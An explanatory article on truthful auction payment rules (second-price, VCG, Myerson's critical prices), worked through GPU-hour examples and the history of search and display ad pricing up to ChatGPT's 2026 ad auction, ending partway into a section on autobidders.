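# Truthful payment rules in AI and multi-agent systems: advertising, computing capacity and tasks

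## What makes a payment rule truthful?

A payment rule sets what participants pay or receive in an auction or other allocation scheme. It is truthful if each participant does best by reporting what the thing on offer is really worth to it. The standard examples are the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and its generalisation, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Economists worked these rules out between 1961 and 1973, with government contracts, public goods and large firms in mind. Computer scientists later applied them to settings where the participants are programs, such as software that buys advertising space for a client, jobs that compete for processors, or agents that offer to take on tasks. Noam Nisan, in an introductory chapter for computer scientists, calls the resulting field algorithmic mechanism design.

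These rules address an information problem. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), an auction exists to get an object to the buyer who can do most with it. But only the buyers know how much they could do with it, and a buyer has a reason to understate this if it expects its answer to affect the price.

### Mechanisms, valuations and money

A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome and payments. A participant's valuation is what an outcome is worth to it, in money or credits, which only the participant knows. Its utility is its valuation minus its payment. For example, a research group that values an hour of computing at 5 dollars and pays 3 dollars for it has a utility of 2 dollars, and a group that gets nothing and pays nothing has a utility of zero. A mechanism is truthful, or dominant-strategy incentive-compatible, if reporting the true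 valuation is at least as good for a participant as any other report, whatever the others report. Participants therefore do not need to guess what anyone else will do.

Without payments, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. The textbook Foundations of Computational Agents gives an example in which three people choose a day to meet. Alice values Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday at 0, 8 and 10, Bob at 3, 4 and 0, and Cory at 11, 7 and 6. A scheduler that picks the day with the highest total picks Tuesday, with 19. Alice prefers Wednesday, so she reports 2 for Tuesday instead of 8. Tuesday's total drops to 13, and Wednesday wins with 16. Changing the voting rule does not solve this problem. Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that, with three or more possible outcomes, the only mechanisms that give everyone a dominant strategy are those in which one participant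 dictates the result. Payments offer a solution because the mechanism can then charge Alice for moving the meeting.

The same textbook explains why designers need to consider only truthful mechanisms. Suppose a mechanism gives each participant a best strategy that involves lying. A designer could write a program that takes in each participant's true preferences and plays that strategy for them. Together, the mechanism and the program form a truthful mechanism with the same results. Economists call this the revelation principle.

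### One GPU-hour, two auctions

Suppose a data centre has one spare GPU-hour (an hour on a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that trains and runs most AI models) and takes sealed bids for it. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder that values the hour at 5 dollars and bids 5 gains nothing, because it either loses or pays the hour's full value. So it bids less, and how much less depends on what it expects its rivals to bid.

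The economist William Vickrey solved a simple version of this problem in his 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. He assumed that each of N bidders draws its value from the same range, starting at zero, with every value in the range equally likely, and that all of them know this. In equilibrium, where no bidder can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs, each bids (N − 1)/N of its value. The bidder in the example bids 2.50 against one rival and 4 against four. To calculate its bid, it needs to know the number of rivals and the range of their values, and it has to trust that they calculate their bids the same way. Vickrey found that when bidders draw from different ranges, the object may go to someone who values it less than a losing bidder does.

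In a second-price auction, the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. The table shows the same bidder's utility for an honest bid, a low bid and a high bid when its true value is 5.

| Highest rival bid | Utility from bidding 3 | Utility from bidding 5 | Utility from bidding 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No entry in the outer columns is higher than the middle entry in the same row, and the general proof makes the same comparison. If the bidder's value is v and the highest rival bid is m, an honest bid wins when m is below v, giving a utility of v − m, and otherwise gives zero.

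Now suppose the bidder overbids, with some b above v. If m is below v, the honest bid and the overbid both win at price m. If m is above b, both lose. The results differ only when m falls between v and b. The overbid then wins, and the bidder pays m for something worth v, a loss of m − v.

Let it underbid instead, at some b below v. If m is below b, both bids win at price m, and if m is above v, both lose. When m falls between b and v, the low bid loses an hour that the honest bid would have won at a profit of v − m. So neither deviation ever helps, and each sometimes hurts. (When m exactly equals one of the bids the tie-break decides the winner, but an honest bidder that ties at its own value gets a utility of zero whether it wins or loses.)

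A truthful payment rule must keep a winner's bid from setting its own price, and it must charge exactly the bid below which the winner would have lost. Vickrey considered whether charging the third-highest bid would be better than charging the second-highest, and found that it would not. Under a third-price rule, the winner's bid does not set its price, but bidders would still bid above their values, because an overbid can win at a profit when the second-highest bid is above their value and the third-highest is below it.

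Vickrey reached the second-price rule by looking for a sealed-bid version of the ordinary ascending auction, where bidding stops at roughly the second-highest value because only one interested bidder remains. He also saw that the rule would save bidders effort, since they only have to work out what the object is worth to them, rather than research the whole market as they would in a first-price auction. The rule also works in procurement auctions, where bidders offer to do a job. The lowest bidder gets the contract, and the buyer pays it the second-lowest bid.

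### From one item to many: the VCG mechanism

With several identical items, the obvious extension is to charge every winner the highest losing bid. Vickrey showed that this is truthful when each bidder wants only one unit, but not when a bidder wants two. Suppose two GPUs are for sale, and a lab values its first at 10 and a second at 6, while a start-up values one at 5. If everyone is honest, the lab wins both and pays 5 for each, for a gain of 16 − 10 = 6. But the lab's bid for the second GPU raises the price of the first, because it makes the start-up lose and the start-up's bid then sets the price. If the lab bids for only one GPU, the start-up wins the other, no losing bid remains, the price falls to zero, and the lab gains 10.

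Three economists arrived at truthful payment rules by different routes. Vickrey imagined a public marketing agency that buys and sells a commodity. For each successive unit that a supplier delivers, the agency pays the price that would have prevailed had the supplier stopped at that unit, and it charges buyers by the corresponding rule. Under this scheme, nobody gains directly from misreporting. But the agency pays out more than it takes in, and Vickrey thought the scheme far too expensive to adopt.

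Public goods raise a similar problem, since each user would like to understate its demand and let others pay. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, proposed that society first assign each person a share of the marginal cost. People then report their demand, and society sets output at the level where the reported demands add up to the marginal cost. Each person's charge has a fixed part, based on the output that would result if the assigned share replaced that person's report. A variable part covers the change from that output to the actual one, priced at the marginal cost minus what everyone else said they would pay. Other people's reports determine the fixed part, and the variable part charges each person the net cost of the change their own report causes. Total contributions always cover the cost and usually exceed it, and Clarke noted that the surplus may tempt participants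 into side arrangements.

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considered a conglomerate whose head allocates resources based on messages from division managers. A manager who cares only about their own division's profit may gain by sending false information. Groves's solution gives each manager their division's profit plus the head's estimate of the other divisions' profits, minus a constant. Each manager's reward then moves one for one with the whole firm's expected profit, and the head does not need to check the messages. Groves stated the result as an equilibrium, in which accurate messages are a manager's best choice if the other managers also behave as the plan intends, which is a weaker property than truthfulness as defined above.

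The principle that joins the three, as *Incentive-based Decentralization* puts it, is to charge each individual what his choice costs everybody else. The VCG mechanism turns this into a formula, which appears in the following form in Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*. Write W₋ᵢ(o) for the total value that everyone except participant i reports for an outcome o. The mechanism chooses the outcome x with the highest total reported value, i included, and charges i

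pᵢ = (the largest W₋ᵢ(o) over all outcomes o) − W₋ᵢ(x).

The first term is the best total the others could have had without i. The second is the total they get in the chosen outcome. The difference is the loss i causes them.

The proof of truthfulness takes a few lines. If the outcome is x, then i's utility is its true value for x, minus the payment, which comes to

(i's true value for x) + W₋ᵢ(x) − (the largest W₋ᵢ(o)).

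Participant i cannot influence the last term, which depends only on the others' reports, so i does best when the mechanism chooses the x that maximises the sum of the first two terms. The mechanism chooses the x that maximises i's reported value plus W₋ᵢ(x). If i reports its true valuation, the two sums are identical, so the mechanism picks the best outcome for i. No other report can lead to a better one, whether or not the others are truthful.

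Two GPUs are again for sale, and there are three bidders. A values the pair at 10 and has no use for a single GPU. B values one at 7, and C values one at 6. Giving both to A produces a total value of 10, and giving one each to B and C produces 13, so B and C win.

| Bidder | Others' best total without it | Others' total in the chosen outcome | Payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
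| B | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Without B, the best use of the GPUs would be to give A the pair, worth 10. With B present, the others get 6, all of it C's, so B pays the difference of 4. By the same reasoning, C pays 3. The seller collects 7, although A offered 10. B and C together displace A, but the formula charges each only for the loss that its own presence adds, given that the other is there.

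The payments also fix the two earlier failures. The lab that wanted two GPUs pays 5 for both, because that is all the start-up loses. This gives the lab a utility of 11, more than the 10 it could get under the uniform price by hiding its second bid. In the meeting example, Alice pays 3 and has a utility of 5 if she is honest, but pays 8 and has a utility of 2 if she lies to get Wednesday.

VCG requires participants to report a lot of information. With 20 different machines for sale, there are over a million possible bundles, and a participant might value each one differently. Caragiannis and colleagues point out that when a resource can be split into any fraction, a full report contains infinitely many numbers, and they call VCG completely impractical in that case.

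### Critical prices

Many practical cases are simpler because a single number, the value of winning, describes each bidder. This is true of a bidder that wants one GPU, and of A, which wants the pair or nothing. Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that a rule for such cases is truthful exactly when it meets two conditions.

The first condition for truthfulness is monotonicity. A rule is monotone if a winner still wins when its value rises and everyone else's stays the same (University of Edinburgh lecture slides, 2026). The second condition is that each winner pays its critical price, the lowest bid with which it would still have won, and losers pay nothing.

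These conditions are sufficient because every step of the second-price proof still holds when the critical price replaces m. They are also necessary, given that losers pay nothing. If two winning bids led to different prices, a bidder due to pay the higher price would submit the other bid. If the common price were below the critical price, a bidder with a value between the two would overbid to win, as happens in the third-price auction. If it were above the critical price, some winners would pay more than their value and would rather lose.

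In the two-GPU example, C bids 6, so B must bid more than 4 for their combined bids to beat A's 10. B's critical price is therefore 4, the same as under the VCG formula, and C's is 3.

The theorem also covers rules that hand out varying amounts. Brown University's *Myerson’s Payment Characterization* (2025) gives a full proof, which starts from two bidder types. Let q(v) be the quantity that a bidder gets when it reports v per unit, and p(v) its payment. A bidder with value v must not gain by reporting a lower t, and a bidder with value t must not gain by reporting v. Putting the two requirements together gives

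v·[q(v) − q(t)] ≥ p(v) − p(t) ≥ t·[q(v) − q(t)].

Since v is larger than t, the outer terms can only be in this order if q(v) is at least q(t), which is monotonicity. And as t moves up towards v, the two outer bounds close in on the middle, so the payment for each extra bit of quantity has to equal the report at which the bidder first obtains it. Summing up from zero, for a bidder that pays nothing when its value is zero,

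p(v) = v·q(v) − ∫₀ᵛ q(z) dz.

Nisarg Shah, in slides for a University of Toronto course, explains that a bidder pays, for every small piece of the allocation, the lowest value that would have won it. Suppose that a bid above 2 wins one GPU-hour and a bid above 5 wins a second. A bidder who values each hour at 8 wins both and pays 2 for the first and 5 for the second, for a total of 7. The formula gives the same total: 16 − (3 + 6) = 7.

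This result is convenient for designers because any monotone rule for choosing winners can be made truthful with the right prices. Designers can also use it to identify rules that resemble the second-price auction but are not truthful. One example is the generalized second-price auction, long the standard way to sell search advertisements, which charges each advertiser the least that keeps its position.

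### Efficiency, revenue, fairness, honesty

Truthful mechanisms don't always have the other virtues people often credit them with, such as efficiency. An efficient mechanism reaches the highest welfare, the total value of the outcome to the participants before payments. VCG is truthful and efficient, but a lottery that gives away the GPU-hour for free is also truthful, because reports don't affect the outcome, and it is wasteful. A rule can also be efficient without being truthful. In Vickrey's symmetric first-price case, everyone shades their bid by the same proportion, so the bidder with the highest value still wins. Caragiannis and colleagues propose a family of rules for dividing a resource in which each participant submits one number and all pay the same unit price. None of these rules is truthful, yet in equilibrium welfare is at least (1 + 2√α)/(1 + √α)² of the maximum, where α is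 a setting between 0 and 1. This guarantee is 75% at α = 1 and about 99% at α = 0.01. The paper proves it for equilibrium and also simulates bidders that learn.

In the symmetric case with N bidders, first-price and second-price auctions bring the seller the same revenue on average, (N − 1)/(N + 1) of the highest possible value, although second-price revenue varies more from sale to sale. When bidders are unequal, either rule can earn more. Vickrey analyzed a case in which one bidder's value is a known number and the other's is random between 0 and 1. He found that the first-price rule earns more when the known value is above about 0.43 and less when it is below.

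A seller that maximizes revenue in a truthful auction usually gives up some efficiency. Myerson's method replaces each value v with a "virtual value", v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), where F is the probability that a bidder's value is at most v and f is the corresponding density. The seller then serves only bidders whose virtual value is not negative, as further lecture notes from Brown University explain. Shah summarizes this, for a single item and well-behaved distributions, as VCG with a reserve price. With one bidder whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the reserve is 5. The seller earns 2.50 on average, but half the time the GPU-hour goes unused even though the bidder values it.

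These payments can seem unfair, since B and C pay 4 and 3 for identical GPUs and the loser offered more than their combined payments. Groves noted that both his prices and the rules for calculating them generally differ between participants. Vickrey criticised his own scheme for favouring large traders over small ones and giving firms a reason to merge.

A payment rule is truthful if a bidder cannot gain by lying about its valuation. The property covers only that report, so a bidder may be honest about what a GPU-hour is worth to it and still lie about what it plans to run or whether it can pay.

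### What the proofs assume

The proofs above are short because they take a good deal for granted. Seven assumptions do most of the work.

- Each bidder knows its valuation, and the valuation does not change during the auction. This is less innocent than it sounds. *Knightian Auctions* considers the sale of a single good to bidders who know their own values only approximately, and proves that no dominant-strategy mechanism can then guarantee much more welfare than giving the good to a random bidder.
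- Each bidder wants the largest profit, in the sense of value minus payment, and is indifferent to what happens to the others. A bidder that likes to see a rival pay more has a reason to overbid whenever it expects to lose.
- The mechanism finds the outcome that really has the highest reported total. If the software settles for a good approximation, the step in the VCG proof where the two sums coincide no longer holds.
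- There is a single round. Vickrey analysed two identical items sold one after the other to N bidders who each want one, with the second-highest bid setting the first item's price. In the first sale each bids only (N − 2)/(N − 1) of its value, because losing leaves a chance to buy more cheaply in the second. With five bidders that is three-quarters.
- Each participant bids under one identity. The VCG formula treats every name on the list as a separate party.
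- Bidders do not collude. Vickrey attached this condition to his own argument for the second-price rule.
- The auctioneer is honest. A first-price winner knows what it owes, but a second-price winner has to take someone's word for the second-highest bid. Vickrey suggested showing that bid to the winner and lodging all bids with a trustworthy third party, so that the seller could not slip in a fake one just below the top. He conceded that if the seller's agent and the top bidder could bribe the runner-up and settle at the third-highest bid, this would be a serious disadvantage of the method.

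## How are online advertisements priced, and which pricing rules are truthful?

Search engines, social networks and, since 2026, ChatGPT sell advertising space by auction. Advertisers submit bids in advance. Each time someone types a query or opens a page, the platform chooses which ads to show and calculates what each advertiser owes. Platforms have moved towards truthful pricing rules and then away from them, as much because of engineering and advertisers' habits as because of theory.

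| Seller | Date | Payment rule | Truthful for advertisers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoTo, later Overture (search) | From 1997 | First-price, per click | No |
| Google search | From February 2002 | GSP | Only with a single ad position |
| Facebook | In use by 2014 | VCG | Yes |
| Google contextual ads | From late 2012 | Close to VCG | Approximately |
| Exchanges for display ads | Usual in 2014 | Second-price | Yes, for one exchange by itself |
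| Google Ad Manager | From 2019 | First-price | No |
| Google AdSense | From 2021 | First-price | No |
| ChatGPT | 2026 | Second-price in OpenAI's description until early November, unclear since | Depends on the rule and on the number of ads |

### Overture's bid cycles

In the mid-1990s, advertisers paid a flat fee to show an ad a fixed number of times, typically a thousand. They negotiated each contract separately and usually had to spend a few thousand dollars a month. In 1997 the search company GoTo, which later became Overture and then part of Yahoo, began letting advertisers bid on a single keyword and pay only when a user clicked (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2007, *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*). The company listed the ads in order of their bids and charged each advertiser its own bid.

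The system was easy to use and soon supplied the ads for Yahoo and MSN, but the bids never settled. Edelman and colleagues show why with an example in which three advertisers compete for two ad positions. The top position gets 200 clicks an hour and the lower one gets 100. We can think of the advertisers as an airline that values a click at $10, a hotel that values it at $4, and a surf school that values it at $2.

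The surf school will not pay more than 2 dollars, so the hotel bids 2.01 to secure a position. The airline then needs to bid only 2.02 for the top position. The hotel responds with 2.03, the airline with 2.04, and so on up to about 3 dollars. At 3.01 the hotel would make 200 × 0.99 = 198 dollars an hour in the top position, but it can make 100 × 1.99 = 199 in the lower one by bidding 2.01. It therefore drops its bid to 2.01, the airline drops to 2.02, and the bids start to climb again. Whatever the three bids are, at least one advertiser would want to change its own.

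Advertisers in this position have a reason to buy software that constantly adjusts their bids, which costs money and creates nothing of value. The software can also reduce the search engine's revenue. Suppose the airline has such software and the other two advertisers change their bids once a day. The hotel gains nothing by bidding above 2.01 dollars, because the software will immediately outbid it. The search engine then earns at most 2.02 dollars a click, even if the airline and the hotel value clicks far more.

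### Google's generalized second-price auction

Google introduced a pay-per-click system, AdWords Select, in February 2002. Its designers saw that an advertiser never wants to pay more than a cent above the bid of the advertiser ranked below it. They made the system charge that amount automatically, so advertisers no longer had to lower their bids by hand when their rivals did. Overture soon switched to the same rule, known as the generalized second-price (GSP) auction. In 2005, GSP auctions brought in over 98% of Google's $6.14 billion revenue.

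Google also changed the ranking. Overture had ranked ads by bid alone, but a search engine that charges per click earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks. Google therefore multiplied each bid by a quality score, which at first was the share of viewers it expected to click the ad. Suppose 5 in 100 viewers click the hotel's ad and it bids 4 dollars, while 2 in 100 click the airline's ad and it bids 6. The hotel's ranking score is 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 and the airline's is 6 × 0.02 = 0.12, so the hotel ranks first. It pays the lowest bid that would have kept it first, which is 0.12 ÷ 0.05 = 2.40 dollars a click.

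If the page has room for only one ad, this weighted rule is truthful. The 2.40 is the hotel's critical price, and the hotel's own bid does not affect it as long as the bid does not affect the quality score. Google later added other factors to the score, such as the relevance of the ad's text and the quality of the page it links to, and advertisers found it harder to see how their prices were set. Edelman and colleagues show that the weights leave the rest of the analysis largely unchanged, so the examples below omit them.

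Google's advertising materials at the time mentioned Vickrey and promised advertisers the benefit of "Nobel Prize–winning economic theory". With one position, that was fair. With several, GSP and VCG charge different amounts. The table shows hourly payments in dollars when all three advertisers bid their true values of 10, 4 and 2. (It ignores the extra cent.)

| Advertiser | Clicks | GSP price per click | GSP payment | VCG payment |
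|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 200 | 4 | 800 | 600 |
| Hotel | 100 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Surf school | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

VCG charges the airline 600 dollars for the losses it causes the hotel and the surf school. The airline's presence moves the hotel from the top position to the lower one, so the hotel loses 100 clicks worth 4 dollars each. It also pushes the surf school off the page, so the school loses 100 clicks worth 2 dollars each. The hotel displaces only the surf school, so it pays 200 dollars under either rule.

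Myerson's theorem also gives this answer. A bid above 2 dollars wins the airline 100 clicks, and a bid above 4 dollars wins it another 100. A truthful rule therefore charges 2 dollars for each of the first 100 clicks and 4 dollars for each of the second 100. GSP charges 4 dollars for each of the 200, so an advertiser in the top position overpays for the clicks it could have won in a lower position, and it may prefer to bid less and take that position.

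When the two positions get 200 and 100 clicks an hour, the airline has no reason to bid below its value. It makes (10 − 4) × 200 = 1,200 dollars an hour in the top position and would make (10 − 2) × 100 = 800 in the lower one. Edelman and colleagues then raise the lower position's clicks to 199. If the airline bids its true value, it still makes 1,200 dollars. If it bids 3 dollars, it falls below the hotel's bid of 4, takes the lower position at 2 dollars a click, and makes (10 − 2) × 199 = 1,592 dollars, which is 392 more with one fewer click.

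Under VCG, the same tactic would reduce the airline's profit. If it bids honestly, it pays 4 dollars for the one click it takes from the hotel and 398 dollars for the 199 clicks it takes from the surf school. Its profit is then 2,000 − 402 = 1,598 dollars. If it bid 3 dollars instead, its profit would be 1,592 dollars.

### When GSP reproduces VCG payments

Bidding truthfully is not always best for an advertiser under GSP. Edelman and colleagues argue that bids can settle only if no advertiser would prefer to trade places with the one directly above it and pay that advertiser's price. By raising its bid, an advertiser can increase what the one above pays without changing its own payment, as long as it keeps its position. The advertiser above can retaliate by bidding slightly below it, which swaps their positions. If the lower advertiser would prefer the swap, it will keep raising its bid,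 and the bids will not settle. The paper calls an equilibrium in which no advertiser would prefer such a swap "locally envy-free".

In one equilibrium of this kind, the payments equal the VCG payments, and every advertiser below the top bids the amount at which it would be indifferent between its own position and the one above.

In the example with 200 and 100 clicks, the surf school bids its full 2 dollars. The hotel makes (4 − 2) × 100 = 200 in the lower position. It would make the same amount at the top if it paid 3 per click, since (4 − 3) × 200 = 200, so it bids 3. The airline can bid its full 10 because nobody's price depends on its bid. GSP now charges the airline 3 × 200 = 600 and the hotel 2 × 100 = 200, just as VCG would with honest bids. In general, each advertiser below the top bids the VCG payment of the advertiser above it, divided by the number of clicks the higher advertiser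 gets.

To arrive at 3 dollars, the hotel has to know what the surf school bids and how many clicks each position gets. If the lower position gets 199 clicks, the same calculation gives a bid of 2.01 dollars. The model assumes that all the advertisers know each other's values. The paper defends this assumption by noting that advertisers can change their bids at any time and learn about their rivals as they go, and that Yahoo let advertisers see competing bids at the time. The model also assumes that a click is worth the same in every position, and the paper cites evidence that purchase rates differ only moderately between positions. Finally, the model assumes that the number of clicks a position gets doesn't depend on which ads appear in it and around it.

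Even under these assumptions, the VCG outcome is only one of many possible GSP outcomes. *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014) gives formulas for the lowest and highest GSP revenue at prices where no advertiser prefers another position. For the airline, the hotel and the surf school, revenue ranges from 800 dollars an hour, which is the VCG revenue, to 1,800. The top of the range is implausible because the surf school would have to bid 4 dollars for clicks worth 2 to it, and the hotel would have to bid 7 for clicks worth 4.

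Edelman and colleagues have a second model, in which advertisers do not know each other's values. A price clock rises from zero, and each advertiser's bid is the price at which it drops out. The surf school leaves at 2. The hotel is now sure of the lower position at 2 dollars a click, so it stays in only until the price reaches 3, where the top position would be no better. They prove that this game has just one equilibrium in continuous strategies and that everyone ends up with the VCG payoff, whatever the distribution of values. No search engine runs such a clock, but they offer it as an approximation of how bids settle when advertisers keep adjusting them.

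Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, examined data from Google's auctions and found that envy-free equilibria described the basic properties of the prices "reasonably accurately". This is some evidence for the general account of GSP bidding, but it does not show that advertisers pay VCG prices, because prices well above those would also fit the account.

### Why Google shelved VCG and later built it

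A few months after Google launched GSP in February 2002, Eric Veach, GSP's main architect, worked out a truthful way to sell clicks and showed it to Varian, who recognised it as VCG. According to Varian and Harris, both of Google, the company seriously considered switching that summer but decided against it for three reasons: GSP was growing so fast that it took up the engineers' time, VCG was harder to explain to advertisers, and advertisers would have had to raise their bids above the level they were used to.

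The last reason is easy to underrate. Suppose the three advertisers have settled on GSP bids of 10, 3 and 2, which bring in 800 dollars an hour, and the search engine switches to VCG before anyone changes a bid. The airline now pays 3 × 100 + 2 × 100 = 500 instead of 600, and revenue falls to 700. Revenue returns to 800 only when the hotel realises that it can safely bid its full 4 dollars. Edelman and colleagues expected advertisers to adjust slowly, and they doubted that theory could predict revenue after a switch. In laboratory experiments, people behave differently in second-price and ascending auctions, although the two are strategically equivalent in theory when bidders know their own values.

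Varian and Harris list VCG as Facebook's rule in 2014. Facebook came to the business later, which may help explain why it could use VCG, since a platform without an existing auction has no old bids to correct.

Google reconsidered VCG in 2012 for its contextual ads, which appear on other publishers' pages and match the text there. By then ads came in many layouts. If one ad is highly relevant and three are so-so, enlarging the best one and showing it alone can bring more clicks than showing all four. Under GSP it was quite difficult to decide when to do this and what to charge. VCG needs no new pricing rule for a new layout, because in any layout each advertiser pays the loss it causes the others.

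Truthful bidding also spared advertisers from having to adjust their bids for a page layout they did not know in advance. Ads in a horizontal row all get similar numbers of clicks, while the numbers in a vertical list can differ a lot. The hotel's GSP bid was 3 dollars when the lower position got half as many clicks as the top one, and 2.01 dollars when it got nearly as many. Under VCG, the hotel bids 4 dollars whichever layout the page uses.

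Similarly, one bid can cover many searches, as when a bid on "dog food" also counts for people who type "pet food". Under VCG, an advertiser can bid what such a visitor is worth to it on average. GSP handles this well only if the advertisers rank in the same order in every auction.

The new auction also had to work alongside ad exchanges, marketplaces where a publisher could offer space when it had no ad of its own to show. Contextual ads competed there with ordinary display ads such as banners, generally in second-price auctions. A contextual advertiser that had lowered its bid to suit GSP would carry that low bid into the exchange, where everyone else was bidding full value. VCG gave contextual advertisers a reason to bid full value too.

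Varian and Harris show that a platform can charge VCG prices click by click, without good estimates of how many clicks each position gets. If everyone in the airline example bids honestly, each click on the airline's ad costs it 4 dollars, the hotel's bid. Each click on the hotel's ad, just below, earns the airline a credit of 2 dollars, the difference between the hotel's bid and the surf school's. That click is worth 4 dollars to the hotel, and without the airline it would have gone to the surf school, for which it is worth 2. After an hour the airline owes 800 dollars and has 200 in credits, so it pays 600.

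The auction went live in late 2012. It wasn't pure VCG, since Google's engineers had to allow for many special cases, and it took more work than the elegant theory might suggest. But it made features such as resizing much simpler to build. Varian and Harris, both Google insiders, wrote that the auction seemed to be working well, but they gave no figures. They also pointed out that it was truthful for advertisers but not necessarily for the publishers whose pages carried the ads. Myerson and Satterthwaite had proved that, in general, no mechanism gives both buyers and sellers a reason to be honest unless someone subsidises it or some worthwhile trades fall through.

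### Display advertising's return to first price

Ad exchanges often sell a single display space for a single view. GSP and VCG are then the same second-price auction, in which honest bidding is best, so display advertising seems the best place for that format. Google nevertheless moved Ad Manager, the system through which publishers sell display ads, to a first-price auction in 2019. It did the same in 2021 with AdSense, its service for placing ads, including contextual ones, on other people's sites.

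One reason to abandon second-price auctions is that they work badly when the result of one auction feeds into another sale. Suppose a publisher offers the same space on two exchanges. The first receives bids of 10 and 2 dollars, and the second receives bids of 6 and 5. Each holds a second-price auction and offers the publisher the resulting price, which is 2 dollars from the first exchange and 5 from the second. The publisher accepts the 5, so the space goes to an advertiser that values it at 6 instead of one that values it at 10. No bidder can do better by changing its own bid, but the first exchange could have won the sale by charging its top bidder the full 10 and passing that on. Exchanges that compete in this way therefore have a reason to switch to first-price auctions, even if truthful bidding has advantages within each exchange.

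A single second-price auction across both exchanges would also solve the problem. The advertiser who bid 10 would win and pay 6. But the exchanges would have to give all their bids to one operator, and the winner would have to trust the operator that 6 was the correct price, a long-standing weakness of second-price rules. Google's undisclosed price adjustments, discussed in a later section, show why advertisers might care about this.

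Revenue is another possible explanation for Google's return to first-price auctions. *Sponsored Search Auctions*, a set of course notes, dates the return to the late 2010s and points out that many advertisers use the same bids in different auctions. If bids stay fixed, a first-price auction earns more than GSP, and GSP earns more than VCG. With bids of 10, 4 and 2 dollars for the positions with 200 and 100 clicks, a first-price auction collects 2,400 dollars an hour, GSP 1,000 and VCG 800. However, advertisers who have to pay their own bids should bid less, and once they do, much or all of the first-price advantage may disappear. The notes give no evidence that revenue was Google's deciding reason.

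The change also turned one argument for VCG into an argument against it. Google had wanted truthful bids for contextual ads partly because the exchanges ran second-price auctions. After 2019, a contextual advertiser whose truthful bid went to a first-price exchange would pay the full value of the space and gain nothing. This may be part of the reason AdSense also switched to first-price auctions two years later.

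Using the first-price rule does not necessarily bring back the bid cycles seen at Overture. Those cycles arose because the same few advertisers competed for the same keyword hour after hour and could see each other's bids. An exchange sells each page view once, and if it keeps the bids sealed, its auction is closer to the one Vickrey analysed in 1961.

### ChatGPT's auction

ChatGPT's ads reached an annualised revenue of 1 billion dollars less than 200 days after launch, with tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI at first worked directly with a small group of advertisers, then began to let businesses buy ads themselves in May 2026 (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*). By the end of August, most campaigns bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, rather than for views. The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers,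 and OpenAI states that they do not influence the answers.

OpenAI's system chooses ads by their relevance to the conversation. An advertiser can describe topics or keywords that might suit its product, but it can't bid on an exact phrase. Its bid therefore covers many conversations of differing value, just as a Google bid can cover several searches. A truthful rule makes bidding simpler here, because the advertiser only has to work out what a click is worth to it on average.

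For several months OpenAI described a rule of roughly this kind, which PPC Land's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT Ads Manager to all US businesses with CPC bidding* reported on in June. On 1 November OpenAI's introductory help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, still included the sentence "We use a relevance-weighted, second-price auction to select among eligible ads." The page also recommended a starting bid of 3 to 5 dollars a click.

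If OpenAI shows one ad and its weights work like Google's quality scores, this auction is truthful for the same reason as the one the hotel won at 2.40 dollars. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* covers a trial in which several advertisers share one placement. OpenAI told advertisers that it would sell these ads by second-price auction too. With several ads, that could mean a GSP auction, in which an advertiser may gain by bidding less than its value, or VCG, and the announcement as MarTech relays it doesn't specify which.

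OpenAI changed this description in early November. *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT Ads Bidding Options* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on 5 November that OpenAI had emailed advertisers that day about new bidding options, available from 9 November, under which advertisers set an average cost target instead of a maximum bid. A Search Engine Journal reporter still saw the second-price sentence on OpenAI's introductory page on 5 November, but it was gone by 10 November. OpenAI's separate page on bidding now said "The final winning auction bid sets the price you pay", and the reporter found the same rule on the introductory page. OpenAI applied this rule to every bidding strategy, including campaigns that still had a maximum bid. By 17 November, OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* gave no pricing rule, although it still told advertisers to set a maximum bid.

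The new sentence sounds like a first-price rule, but it may not be one. Under the new options, OpenAI's software sets the bid in each auction. "Final" could refer to a bid that the software has already lowered to the least that would win, in which case the advertiser would pay roughly the second price. It could also be loose wording in a help page that isn't written for specialists in auction theory.

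OpenAI's earlier documentation doesn't decide the question either. *Conversion-Optimized Campaigns*, a page for developers from September, covers campaigns in which the advertiser bids for a purchase but pays for clicks. It leaves the price of a click to "the auction". *Conversion-optimized Campaigns*, a help page from late October, adds that the advertiser's maximum bid is not the price charged for a purchase. Both statements are consistent with either rule. Suppose an advertiser bids 100 dollars for a purchase, and the software expects 3 clicks in 100 to lead to one. The software would then bid about 3 dollars for a click. The advertiser might pay the full 3 dollars for that click or a lower price, but it would not pay 100 dollars in either case.

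An advertiser that still sets a maximum bid therefore cannot tell whether it is safe to bid its true value for a click.

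## What happens to truthfulness when software sets the bids?

Many advertisers now give a goal and a budget to a program called an autobidder, which bids for them in each auction. The proofs that second-price and VCG auctions are truthful assume that every bidder maximizes profit. Autobidders usually have a different goal, such as getting the most clicks at an average cost of $4 each. This changes who wins the auctions and means that an advertiser can misstate its goal to the software.

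### From a target to a bid

ChatGPT's advertising system is going through this change. The average cost targets that OpenAI has offered since 9 November 2026 replace maximum bids in new campaigns, and OpenAI will retire the old caps altogether on 1 January 2027, according to the email that Schwartz reproduces. Advertising platforms commonly offer three kinds of target:

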